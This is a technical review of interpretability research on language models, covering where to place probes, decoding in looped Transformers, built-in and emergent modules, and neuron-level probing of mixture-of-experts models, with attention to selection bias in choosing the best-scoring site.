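| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

On average, LN2 at 60% depth beat the final residual stream by 2.44 points and recovered 86.0% of the joint gain. The best residual-stream layer, chosen separately for each model, recovered only 39.3%. Moving the residual-stream probe from the last block to 60% depth gained about half a point, and switching to LN2 in that block gained another two points. Across tasks, the effect ranged from a gain of 10.9 points on a set of Polish reviews to a loss of 2.7 on Korean sarcasm.

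These differences are large enough to change a comparison that uses one site per layer. Llama3 3B leads Qwen3 8B by 1.3 points on the final residual stream, but the two tie on LN2 at 60% depth. The choice of site can also change which depth looks most useful. In Llama3 1B, probes on the residual stream score lower at 60% depth than at the end, while probes on LN2 do best around the middle of the model.

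Some architectures have no LN2 site, so reading LN2 everywhere would not solve the problem. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) lists the points where the residual stream can be read in different Transformers. GPT-J runs attention and the feedforward network in parallel on the same input, so it has no normalisation between them, and its 28 blocks give 29 points. Li's profile of the small Transformer also has one point per block, so it can't show whether attention or the feedforward network made the verdict readable in layer 4.

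### Why does a normalised copy of the stream probe better?

LN2 contains no information that RC1 lacks. All nine models use RMSNorm, a simpler form of LayerNorm that divides each token's vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. This discards the vector's size. LN2 is as wide as the residual stream, so the probe has the same number of weights at both. RC2 also differs from LN2 because it includes the output of the block's feedforward network.

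One likely reason for LN2's advantage is that normalising token vectors before averaging them keeps large vectors from dominating the average. Suppose a text has two tokens, with vectors (10, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (5, 0.5), which almost ignores the second token. With gains of 1, RMSNorm turns them into (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), so both tokens count equally and the average becomes (0.71, 0.71). Leaving out special tokens removes a massive activation on a start-of-text marker, but not one on an ordinary word. If this is the reason, the advantage might disappear for a probe that reads a single token, because its input involves no averaging.

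The probe's training may also favour LN2, since activation scale affects probes that are regularised or stopped early. In a parallel study of vision models, Odonnat and colleagues standardised the features and allowed the classifier up to 1,000 training iterations. Their appendix describes no standardisation for the language models. The averaged vectors go straight into the benchmark's logistic regression, which has a fixed penalty on large weights and stops after at most 100 iterations. The regression trains on only 8 to 16 examples per label, and the benchmark repeats this ten times with new samples.

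The scale of the vectors matters more than usual when there are so few examples. A task with three labels provides at most 48 training examples, while the vectors at LN2 have between 1,152 and 4,096 coordinates, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling perfectly in many different ways. The penalty and the size of each coordinate determine which of these fits training produces, and therefore how well the probe does on new texts. RMSNorm keeps the overall size of the vectors roughly constant, so part of the 2.44 points could come from easier probe training, but the results can't show how much.

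In the vision results, which used standardised features, LN2 was the best site in only 9.3% of 270 model-dataset pairs, while Act was best in 64.8%. RC2 was best in 5.9%, so the end of the block can be a poor site even with standardisation. Standardisation may explain why LN2 lost its lead, but the vision models were also trained differently and had far more labelled examples.

Other studies have found that different sites work best. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests did best on attention and feedforward activations, which scored 7% to 12% higher than the residual stream on a log-scaled measure of how well the probe separates harmful from harmless text. There is probably no single best site for all tasks.

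Rerunning the language probes with standardised features would test the training explanation. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) standardised the features at all nine sites it probed in each of 30 blocks. To test the averaging explanation, one could scale every token's vector in RC2 to the same length before averaging. Someone who only wants a good classifier doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but it matters for comparing architectures, because a network with better-scaled activations would seem to represent more.

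### Choosing the best site after seeing the test results

Odonnat and colleagues call the joint gain an "oracle" gain because they found the best site by comparing test scores, so no one could count on achieving it in practice. The search covered 128 sites in Llama3 1B and 384 in Gemma3 12B, and some of the gain may be luck.

Comparing the best of four boundaries in a modular network with the best of several hundred sites in a Transformer would favour the Transformer, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate accuracy more than the highest of a few. If all sites in a network were equally good, and each measured accuracy had an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 4 sites would look about 0.5 points better than it is, and the best of 384 about 1.5 points better. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring sites share much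 of their error.

Using LN2 at 60% depth requires no search for each new model, but Odonnat and colleagues chose this setting using the same nine models and 24 tasks on which they report its gains, and held none out for an independent test. The best depths ranged from 50% to 70%, and they took the midpoint. LN2 looks like a fairly safe choice for these model families, since it would still have performed best on most of the remaining models if any one had been left out. The depth is less certain, because the optimum was about 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3.

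### Eight blocks or 132 layers

In an ordinary Transformer, every block has its own weights and runs once, so the number of distinct blocks (the parameter depth) equals the number of times a token passes through a block (the computed depth). A looped Transformer reuses blocks, so its computed depth is greater than its parameter depth. Huginn-3.5B, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, has eight blocks, with two in a "prelude", four in a recurrent core (R1 to R4) and two in a "coda" that prepares the prediction. With 32 passes through the core, its computed depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Ouro-1.4B runs its whole stack of 24 blocks four times, for a computed depth of 96, according to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026).

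There are other ways to count. *The Ignition Index* (2026) treats each pass through Huginn's core as one "pseudo-layer", which gives 36 points at 32 passes. The number of passes is also a setting that anyone running the model can change. If we apply Odonnat and colleagues' rule for 60% depth to Huginn, it selects a different place under each count:

| Way of counting | Number of layers | Layer at 60% depth |
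|---|---|---|
| Distinct blocks | 8 | R3, on no particular pass |
| Block applications, 32 passes | 132 | R1 on pass 20 |
| Block applications, 16 passes | 68 | R3 on pass 10 |
| One point per pass, 32 passes | 36 | The end of pass 20 |

Huginn's core starts from random noise and receives the prelude's output again on every pass. As in a modular network, a property can therefore become easier to decode at a later site partly because more input has entered since the earlier one.

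In some looped models, a whole pass matches an ordinary network better than a single layer does. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined how attention mixes information between tokens at each stage, and found that each pass of Ouro went through stages similar to those of an entire Llama model. Plotting Ouro's 96 block applications on one depth axis would therefore place four similar sequences end to end. Huginn's stages did not resemble those of any ordinary Transformer in the comparison, so neither rule gives it an obvious counterpart.

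### Two decoding methods that disagree

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether Huginn works through arithmetic problems step by step inside its loop. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and ran 16 passes of the loop. They decoded the state after every block in two ways, neither of which requires training a new probe. The logit lens normalises the state and feeds it directly to the model's output layer, which turns it into scores for possible next tokens. The coda lens sends the state through the two coda blocks first.

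The logit lens ranked the token that the model eventually produced high after most core blocks but much lower after R4 on every pass, whereas the coda lens ranked it high after R4 and low after the others. From one R4 state, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. At R1, the logit lens produced mostly digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification".

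The coda lens shows that Huginn's R4 state holds number-related information in a form that the output layer can't read directly. A study that used only the logit lens might have concluded that the answer disappears at the end of every pass and then reappears. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because both the coda and the next pass use its output. The coda's failure at R1 is only weak evidence that information is missing there, since the coda normally receives only R4's output.

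*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found a much flatter profile in the same model. The logit lens's top choice matched Huginn's output at 15% to 25% of positions throughout the loop. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp drops at R4, although this study counted exact matches on eight prompts, while Lu and colleagues tracked the rank of one token in arithmetic questions.

Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results. If Huginn solved 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, for example, 6 might become readable before 7. In 67 problems that Huginn solved correctly, the intermediate and final results rose in rank together during the early passes, which gave little evidence of separate steps. They noted that their methods could have missed subtler or more distributed steps.

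Trained probes can find steps that a model's output layer does not reveal. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studied small looped models that follow a chain of memorised facts from one entity to the next. Probes could decode the intermediate entities in the right order. But at the position where the model gives its answer, any entity earlier than the second-to-last was the output layer's top prediction in at most 6.7% of chains. Some of this gap may arise because the probes could also read other positions.

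Massoli and colleagues then tested whether one of these models uses the intermediate entities. At a single token, they replaced only the part of the state along the probe's directions with the corresponding part from another question. When they did this at passes 2 to 5, the final answer followed the transplanted entity in 79% to 97% of cases, compared with 10% to 21% for random directions. This is causal evidence that the model used what the probes decoded, but it comes from one small model and doesn't show that Huginn works the same way.

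### When steps and facts become readable in a loop

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary Transformers of equal computed depth. The looped model ran four blocks eight times, while the ordinary one had 32 separate blocks and eight times as many parameters. Each prompt listed the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order, and the model had to name the node a given number of steps from a starting node.

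At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped model solved the task in all five training runs and the ordinary model in none. At 0.0003, the ordinary model solved it in four of five runs. On four-step questions, probes of the looped model found successive nodes a few blocks apart and the answer by block 16, but probes of the ordinary model trained at 0.0003 found nothing beyond the starting node for 25 blocks, then all four nodes between blocks 26 and 30. The same difference appeared on eight-step questions when both models were trained at 0.0003.

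However, the ordinary model also developed a gradual profile when Sesodia and colleagues trained it to predict the next token from blocks 8, 16 and 24 as well as from the last one, so weight sharing is not necessary for such a profile. One pass also does not always correspond to one step of the task. Most models with 16 passes took about one step per pass, while those with four passes took several steps in each.

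Massoli and colleagues found a similar effect of training on the recall of single facts. They trained looped models with an 11-layer block on invented biographies, then measured when facts such as a person's employer became readable. Their score is

*M* = log₂ *K* − CE,

where *K* is the number of possible values and CE is the prediction error (cross-entropy) in bits. Uniform guessing scores 0. A perfect prediction scores log₂ *K*, or 7.64 bits for one of 200 birth cities. They used both the model's own output layer and a tuned lens, which learns a linear map and an offset at each depth to translate the state for that output layer.

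The more people a model had memorised, the later the facts became readable. The table shows how many passes the tuned lens needed to reach 95% of its final score, averaged over five facts per person:

| People memorised | Model with 4 passes | Model with 8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 (50% of the passes) | 3.9 (48%) |
| 50,000 | 3.0 (74%) | 5.5 (69%) |
| 100,000 | 3.8 (94%) | 6.7 (84%) |

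Percentage depth works fairly well here for comparing models with different numbers of passes, since doubling the passes nearly doubles the number needed to reach the threshold. But the same architecture can reach it between 48% and 94% of the way through, depending on how much it has memorised and how many passes it has. A difference of that size between two architectures could therefore come from their training data.

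Facts also became readable earlier in the looped models than in ordinary Transformers of equal computed depth. The looped models reached half their final score at 23% to 65% of their depth, while ordinary models of the same width reached it at 81% to 88%. Narrower ordinary models, with about as many parameters as the looped ones, reached it at 93% to 99%. The ordinary models had only one training run per setting.

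The delay disappeared when Massoli and colleagues trained the looped models to predict correctly after every pass, with a separate normalisation before the output layer for each pass. In all eight configurations, almost all the information was readable after the first pass. The models trained only on their final output had scored between −0.6 and 5.3 bits at that point with the tuned lens, and between −94 and −1 with their own output layer. Final scores barely changed. The late recall therefore resulted from how the models were trained, and a looped architecture can produce either early or late recall.

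## Language models with modules built in or found after training

In language models with built-in modules, a module may perform only part of the function its name suggests, or may not specialise at all. Ordinary Transformers develop functional divisions during training, but these cut across layers and sometimes across individual neurons. These findings cast doubt on two assumptions that comparisons like Li's invite, namely that a modular network is easy to interpret because its parts have names, and that a Transformer has no modules because nobody designed any.

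### Four experts in every block

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) started with ordinary pretrained language models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of every Transformer block and called them the language, logic, social and world experts, after four networks in the human brain. At each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one of the four experts. The resulting models, called MiCRo, use about as many parameters per token as the originals.

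The copies start out identical, so training has to make them different. The first stage used 3,055 worked solutions to problems in logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. GPT-4o had labelled each sentence with the expert that should process it, and each token was routed according to these labels. Only the experts were trained. The second stage used the same examples to train the router to choose among the experts, which were frozen. The third and longest stage trained the whole model on 939,000 general instructions and answers, without any constraint to keep the experts in their roles. In the version based on Llama 3.2 1B, the routing hardly changed during this stage.

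These modules restrict information much less than THEIA's engines do. Each expert has its own attention and can read all earlier tokens, including those that other experts processed. The Bayes ceiling for a given token is therefore the same whichever expert receives it, and a probe on the "social" expert could read as much about arithmetic as a probe on any other. But a token has an output only from the expert that processed it, so a probe on one expert can use only the tokens selected for that expert.

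MiCRo has two baselines, both trained on the same total amount of data. One, called MoB, has the same four copies and a router, but no sentence labels and no stages. The other, Dense, is the original model without copies. Comparing MiCRo with MoB shows what the staged training adds, and comparing it with Dense shows what the whole design costs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), a broad exam (MMLU) and a mix of hard reasoning tasks (BBH):

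| Base model | Design | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Dense | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MoB | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dense | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MoB | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues write that MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable baselines. MiCRo clearly beats MoB on GSM8K, but its larger version scores 3.2 points below Dense on MMLU and 2.1 below on BBH, and both gaps are well beyond the standard errors. Splitting these two trained models into experts lowered their accuracy, and the staged training recovered part of it.

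To test whether the experts do what their names suggest, the researchers removed them one at a time. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fell sharply without the logic expert and rose slightly without the social expert. Removing the language expert lowered performance on most benchmarks. On MMLU and BBH, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several. This is causal evidence that the division matters. But the router sends most arithmetic tokens to the logic expert, so removing it forces them through experts with little training on such tokens. Removing an equally heavily used expert from MoB would show how much of the drop comes from this rerouting alone.

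In a second test, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a method that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. They compared the responses of MiCRo's units to two kinds of input, such as sentences and lists of non-words, and checked which experts contained the most selective 10% of units. Units selective for demanding tasks were concentrated in the logic expert. Units selective for language were more common in the language expert in early layers, but in the world expert in later ones. The test for social reasoning, which had only 10 pairs of examples, did not clearly identify the social expert.

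Whether the experts specialised depended on how much of the Transformer block each one contained. Most mixture-of-experts models copy only the feedforward network and share the attention. In a version of MiCRo built that way, the same training produced specialised experts in the 1B Llama model but not in the 3B one. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that most of the apparent expert modularity in Command A+, a much larger routed model, disappeared under a causal test.

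### Two residual streams instead of one

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, divided the residual stream instead of the blocks. Their token stream *t* starts as the token embeddings, and only attention writes to it. Their context stream *e* starts at zero, and only the feedforward networks write to it. Leaving out normalisation, each layer computes

*t*′ = *t* + Attn(*t* + *e*, *t*)

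*e*′ = *e* + FFN(*t* + *e*).

The first input to attention determines which tokens it looks at, and the second is the content it copies.

In any pre-norm Transformer, an analyst can add up the attention outputs and the feedforward outputs separately after training, so keeping the two sums apart does not in itself restrict the model. The restriction is that attention copies content from *t* alone. A feedforward network's output at one position can affect later attention weights, but attention can't copy that output to another position, whereas in an ordinary Transformer it could. Any property that a probe finds in *t* therefore comes from token embeddings that attention has combined.

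Kerce and Fox also restricted communication between attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer. In the dense version, a full matrix mixes all 516 coordinates of the heads' outputs. In the strictest version, the heads stay isolated. An intermediate version, Kronecker mixing, lets each head add scaled copies of the other heads' vectors to its own. With six heads, each matrix has 36 weights, few enough to inspect one by one, compared with about 266,000 in the dense version.

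The models were tiny, with about 29 million parameters, and learned from school materials. The restrictions had these costs in validation loss:

| Restriction | Loss without it | Loss with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two streams instead of one | 2.58 | 2.67 | 3.5% |
| Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.42 | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Isolated heads in attention | 2.42 | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Isolated heads in attention and feedforward | 2.42 | 2.62 | 8% |

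Kerce and Fox report that their recommended design increases the loss by 2.5% and their strictest one by 8%. However, the baseline with a loss of 2.42 already has two streams, so these figures exclude the increase in the first row. If the increases add up, the recommended design has about 6% higher loss than an ordinary Transformer, and the strictest about 12% higher. These sums are rough because the first row comes from shorter training with a different vocabulary. The percentages also understate the change in the model's predictions, since the loss is a logarithm. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, a rise from 2.42 to 2.62 makes the correct next token about 18% less probable on geometric average.

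At test time, Kerce and Fox removed one stream at a time. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream, so both streams matter and the token stream matters more. Kerce and Fox also take this as confirmation that the streams have separate functions, but evidence of that would be one kind of prediction that gets worse only without the token stream and another that gets worse only without the context stream.

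The 36% may also be too high. Replacing *t* with the embeddings of random words raised the loss by 28%, less than setting it to zero did. The paper's text, however, describes the random words as more harmful. Some of the increase from zeroing could come from giving later layers inputs unlike any in training.

Isolating the attention heads made individual heads easier to interpret. In the isolated model, one head attended most strongly to the correct antecedent of a pronoun or description in 48.3% of cases. In the dense model, this ability was spread across heads that each did so in 25% to 30% of cases.

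### Modules that nobody designed

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for modules in six ordinary Transformers with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used 46 tasks in four domains: language (8), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

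For every hidden neuron in the feedforward networks, they computed

attribution = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) × ∂*L*/∂*z*,

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and *L* is the score of the right answer minus the score of the other one. The first factor is large if the neuron responds to the difference between the prompts, and the second if the output is sensitive to the neuron. Their product estimates the effect of activation patching without a separate run for each neuron. Han and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the prompt and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest total attribution for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

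They measured overlap as the number of neurons that two tasks share, divided by the number that either task uses. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, two tasks share about 457 neurons if they are in the same domain and about 117 if they are not. Two random sets of that size would share about 2, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would predict.

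The researchers then intervened. While a model worked on one task, they took the top neurons of a different task and set them to the values they would have had on the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, but by only 2.5 points when they came from different domains, a ratio of about ten. By domain, the results were:

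| Domain of the altered neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 44 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 11 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4 |

The overall ratio depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs and includes some closely related tasks, such as addition in digits and addition in words. Weighting all four domains equally gives average drops of 19.1 and 2.4 points, a ratio of about eight. The difference for social reasoning alone is not statistically significant.

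A model also looks more modular when only its most important neurons are counted, and its modules have no clear outer boundary. In Qwen2.5-32B, altering the top 0.05% of neurons did 12.9 times as much damage within a domain as outside it. For the top 5%, the ratio was only 2.6, and tasks in other domains lost 16.6 points.

The main control is GPT-2, a much smaller model that can do the language tasks but fails at the reasoning ones. If the pattern came only from the prompts or the method, it should appear there too. GPT-2 showed a weaker version of it, with 2.7 times as much overlap within domains as across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it is not decisive, because GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair, so its attributions for those tasks may be little more than noise.

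In another control, Han and colleagues tested more directly whether similar wording explains the result. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping them by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39.

The important neurons for all four domains lie mainly in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons are also common in early layers. Probes on the whole output of a middle or late layer might decode all four kinds of information equally well. In that case, comparing probe accuracy across layers would not show that largely different neurons support each kind.

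### Modules in a rotated basis

Ranking neurons can miss a module that doesn't coincide with any set of neurons. Suppose two neurons encode two independent properties *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1:

*h*₁ = (*a* − *b*)/√2 and *h*₂ = (*a* + *b*)/√2.

Each neuron depends equally on both properties, so neither looks specialised. But a rotation by 45 degrees separates them:

(*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 = *a* and (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/√2 = *b*.

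Suppose the rest of the network reads *a* and *b* from the signs of these two expressions and guesses a property when its expression is zero. Setting neuron 1 to zero leaves only *h*₂, which is zero whenever *a* and *b* differ. The network then gets both properties right half the time and guesses the other half, so its accuracy is 75%.

| Set to zero | Accuracy for *a* | Accuracy for *b* |
|---|---|---|
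| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
| The direction of *a* | 50% | 100% |
| The direction of *b* | 100% | 50% |

The two functions seem inseparable when neurons are ablated, but ablating directions produces a double dissociation, in which each intervention destroys one function and spares the other. Rotating the activations doesn't change what a linear probe can read, so probe accuracy can't show whether a module lines up with neurons.

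Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such directions in trained networks. They multiplied the activation vector by a learned matrix and divided the result into three blocks of coordinates, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. The matrix could be one of three types. A permutation just reorders the neurons, so it can separate the functions only if they occupy different neurons. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activations, which is enough to separate the functions in the example above. A general invertible matrix can also separate directions that are not perpendicular, as when *h*₁ = *a* + *b* and *h*₂ = *b*.

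In language models, the two functions were syntax and semantics. Saha and colleagues averaged each sentence's token vectors at the second-to-last layer. They trained the matrix to bring paraphrases together in the semantic block, and sentences with the same grammar but different words together in the syntactic block. On new sentences, they tested which block was better at finding a match. The syntax score is

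(accuracy of the syntactic block − accuracy of the semantic block) / accuracy of the syntactic block,

with both accuracies measured on finding a grammatical match. The semantics score swaps the roles. A score of 0 means that the blocks do equally well, and 1 means that the wrong block never finds the match. When only the nearest neighbour counted, the scores were:

| Type of matrix | Syntax score | Semantics score |
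|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |

These numbers are for Pythia-410M according to the caption, but for GPT-2 XL according to the text. Most of the improvement comes from rotation, so syntax and semantics are much easier to separate by direction than by neuron. The separation also held at every layer, so it does not correspond to a boundary between layers.

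The scores are weaker evidence of modules than they look. They are relative, so accuracies of 80% and 5% give the same 0.94 as accuracies of 16% and 1%. Also, if two properties can be read linearly along different directions, some invertible matrix will always give each its own coordinate. Saha and colleagues limit how strongly the matrix may stretch the activations, and they report control experiments on vision models to show that the method doesn't create the structure it finds. Even rotation is not a demanding test in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because two random directions there are nearly perpendicular.

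Ablation could show whether a network uses the two blocks separately, but Saha and colleagues tested the language models only by retrieval. They did run ablations on small recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. One task required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another required it to report the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues measured how cleanly ablation could disrupt either of these two tasks without disrupting the other, on an index where 0 means no double dissociation.

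In networks with the tanh nonlinearity, the index was 0.00 for groups of neurons chosen by their activity and 0.08 for the best permutation. It rose to 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with an invertible matrix. In networks with the softplus nonlinearity, it was 0.59 for groups of neurons. Someone analyzing only individual neurons would have concluded that the softplus networks were modular and the tanh networks were not, although both had separable functions. Comparing two architectures with different nonlinearities could be misleading in the same way.

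### Probing sites without marked boundaries

None of these four studies rests on the accuracy of ordinary layer-wise probes, and each reads and intervenes in different places:

| Study | Where it reads | Where it ablates |
|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Router choices, and units in each expert at each layer | Whole experts |
| Kerce and Fox | Attention weights of single heads | One whole stream |
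| Han and colleagues | Feedforward neurons at the last prompt token | The top neurons for another task |
| Saha and colleagues, language models | Averaged token vectors, mainly at the second-to-last layer | No ablation |
| Saha and colleagues, recurrent networks | The hidden state | One block of transformed coordinates, at every time step |

When a model is designed with separate modules, the analyst can choose where to probe before training starts. In MiCRo, that site is the output of the logic expert, and in the Dual-Stream Transformer, it is the token stream. A trained Transformer may contain a similar division, but the analyst has to search for it, and the result depends on the tasks, the number of neurons counted and the kind of matrix allowed. Testing the chosen site on new tasks reduces the bias from picking the best of many sites, as Han and colleagues did when they ablated one task's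 neurons while the model performed another.

A fairer comparison would run the same search in both networks, because searching only the Transformer would leave the designed boundaries untested. In MiCRo, one could rank neurons by attribution on arithmetic tasks and count how many of the top-ranked neurons belong to the logic expert. If these neurons were spread evenly over all four experts, the logic expert's boundary would be a poor guide to where the network does arithmetic.

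The small Transformer that Li compared with THEIA could be a good test case. THEIA computes the order value and the set value in separate engines, while the Transformer might compute them along separate directions within one layer. One could test this by erasing each direction in turn and checking whether the verdict changes as if only the corresponding value were missing. If it did, the Transformer would have counterparts of two of THEIA's engines at a single point on its depth profile.

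## Mixture-of-experts models compared with dense Transformers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single large feedforward network in each Transformer block with many small ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. An ordinary Transformer is usually called a dense model because every token passes through all its weights.

Unlike the four experts in MiCRo, these experts have no roles assigned in advance. But if training makes each expert more specialized, its neurons might be easier to interpret than those of a dense model. Probes on single neurons seem to support this. However, the comparison gives MoE models many more sites to probe and often an easier task at the best-scoring site. Either advantage could give MoE models higher scores even if their neurons were no easier to interpret.

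### How a router chooses experts

For a token whose normalised vector is *x*, an MoE layer with *N* experts outputs

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*), with *n* = *N*,

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ is its routing weight. To compute the weights, the router multiplies *x* by a matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the few highest scores and turns them into weights, usually with a softmax. All other experts have a weight of zero and do not run.

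Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and *x* has two coordinates, which the router uses directly as scores. A token with *x* = (2, 1) scores 2 for A and 1 for B, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If both experts run, the output is 0.73A(*x*) + 0.27B(*x*). If the model runs only one expert per token, this token goes to A and B computes nothing for it. A token with *x* = (1, 3) goes to B.

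An MoE model has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of parameters active for any one token. Mixtral-8x7B runs two of the eight experts in each layer, and *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) reports that it has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active per token. OLMoE-1B-7B runs 8 of the 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and has 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active.

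### Single-neuron probes in 12 models

Neurons in dense models are often polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. An expert that handles fewer concepts should have less need for superposition. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested this idea on six MoE and six dense models, using 58 yes-or-no concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents, 20 elements of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit.

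For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They read the hidden vector *h* inside a dense feedforward network or inside a single expert, and applied a method called *k*-sparse probing. It first scores every neuron *j* by how much its average activation differs between positive and negative examples:

*a*ⱼ = |mean(*h*ⱼ given the concept) − mean(*h*ⱼ without it)|.

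It then keeps the *k* neurons with the highest scores and trains a linear classifier on those alone. Herbst and colleagues used values of *k* from 1 to 64. If a probe with *k* = 1 does well, one neuron is enough to detect the concept.

They scored each probe by F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right and recall *R* is the share of positive examples it finds. For every concept and every *k*, they trained a probe on each layer of the dense models and on each expert in each layer of the MoE models, then reported the best one.

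At *k* = 1, the best experts often scored close to 1, and dense models did clearly worse. Dense models narrowed the gap as *k* grew and the probe could combine neurons. In each pair, nearly every concept scored higher in the MoE model. Herbst and colleagues plot the averages on axes from about 0.8 to 1.0 but do not state the values, so the average gap at *k* = 1 cannot be much more than 0.2.

OLMoE-1B-7B also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size with seven times as many active parameters. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that sparse routing rather than capacity makes the neurons cleaner. They also found that scores rose as models used a smaller fraction of their experts per token. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

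Even if accurate, a high score at *k* = 1 shows only that one neuron detects the concept, and that neuron may also respond to other things. A neuron that fires on both digits and French words can score well as a digit detector if the test contains little French. Calling a neuron monosemantic, or specific to one concept, would require checking everything that activates it.

### The best of 1,024 experts against the best of 32 layers

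The configurations that Herbst and colleagues list show how unequal the search was for the OLMo models:

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Candidate sites | 1,024 experts | 16 layers | 32 layers |
| Neurons per site | 1,024 | 8,192 | 11,008 |
| Neurons in total | 1,048,576 | 131,072 | 352,256 |
| Average test tokens per site | about 156 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

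The last row follows from the data split. Each probe was trained on 75% of its tokens, and its F1 was computed on the other 25%. A dense layer processes all 5,000 tokens, which leaves 1,250 for testing. An OLMoE expert processes an eighth of them on average, or 625, which leaves about 156. The paper describes no separate set of tokens for choosing the site, so it apparently used the same test scores to choose the best site and to report that site's result.

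The highest score is likely to be inflated, as in the search across sites within Transformer blocks, and more so when each score is noisier. Suppose the probe at every site in both models would be right 90% of the time on unlimited data, which for balanced classes also means an F1 of about 0.90. On average, the best of 1,024 independent experts would score about 96.8% with 156 test tokens, while the best of 32 dense layers would score about 91.7% with 1,250. OLMoE would then lead by about 5 points through chance alone, even though no expert is better than any dense layer.

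That estimate is somewhat high because sites differ in quality and share some of their error. Even if only ten experts and three dense layers were close to the best, though, the lead would still be about 3 points, mainly because the experts' test sets are much smaller.

Rarely used experts could add to the problem. If an expert receives 40 of the 5,000 tokens, its test set has 10, and a probe that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all 10 right. Among 20 such experts, at least one perfect score is almost certain. The paper mentions no minimum number of tokens per expert.

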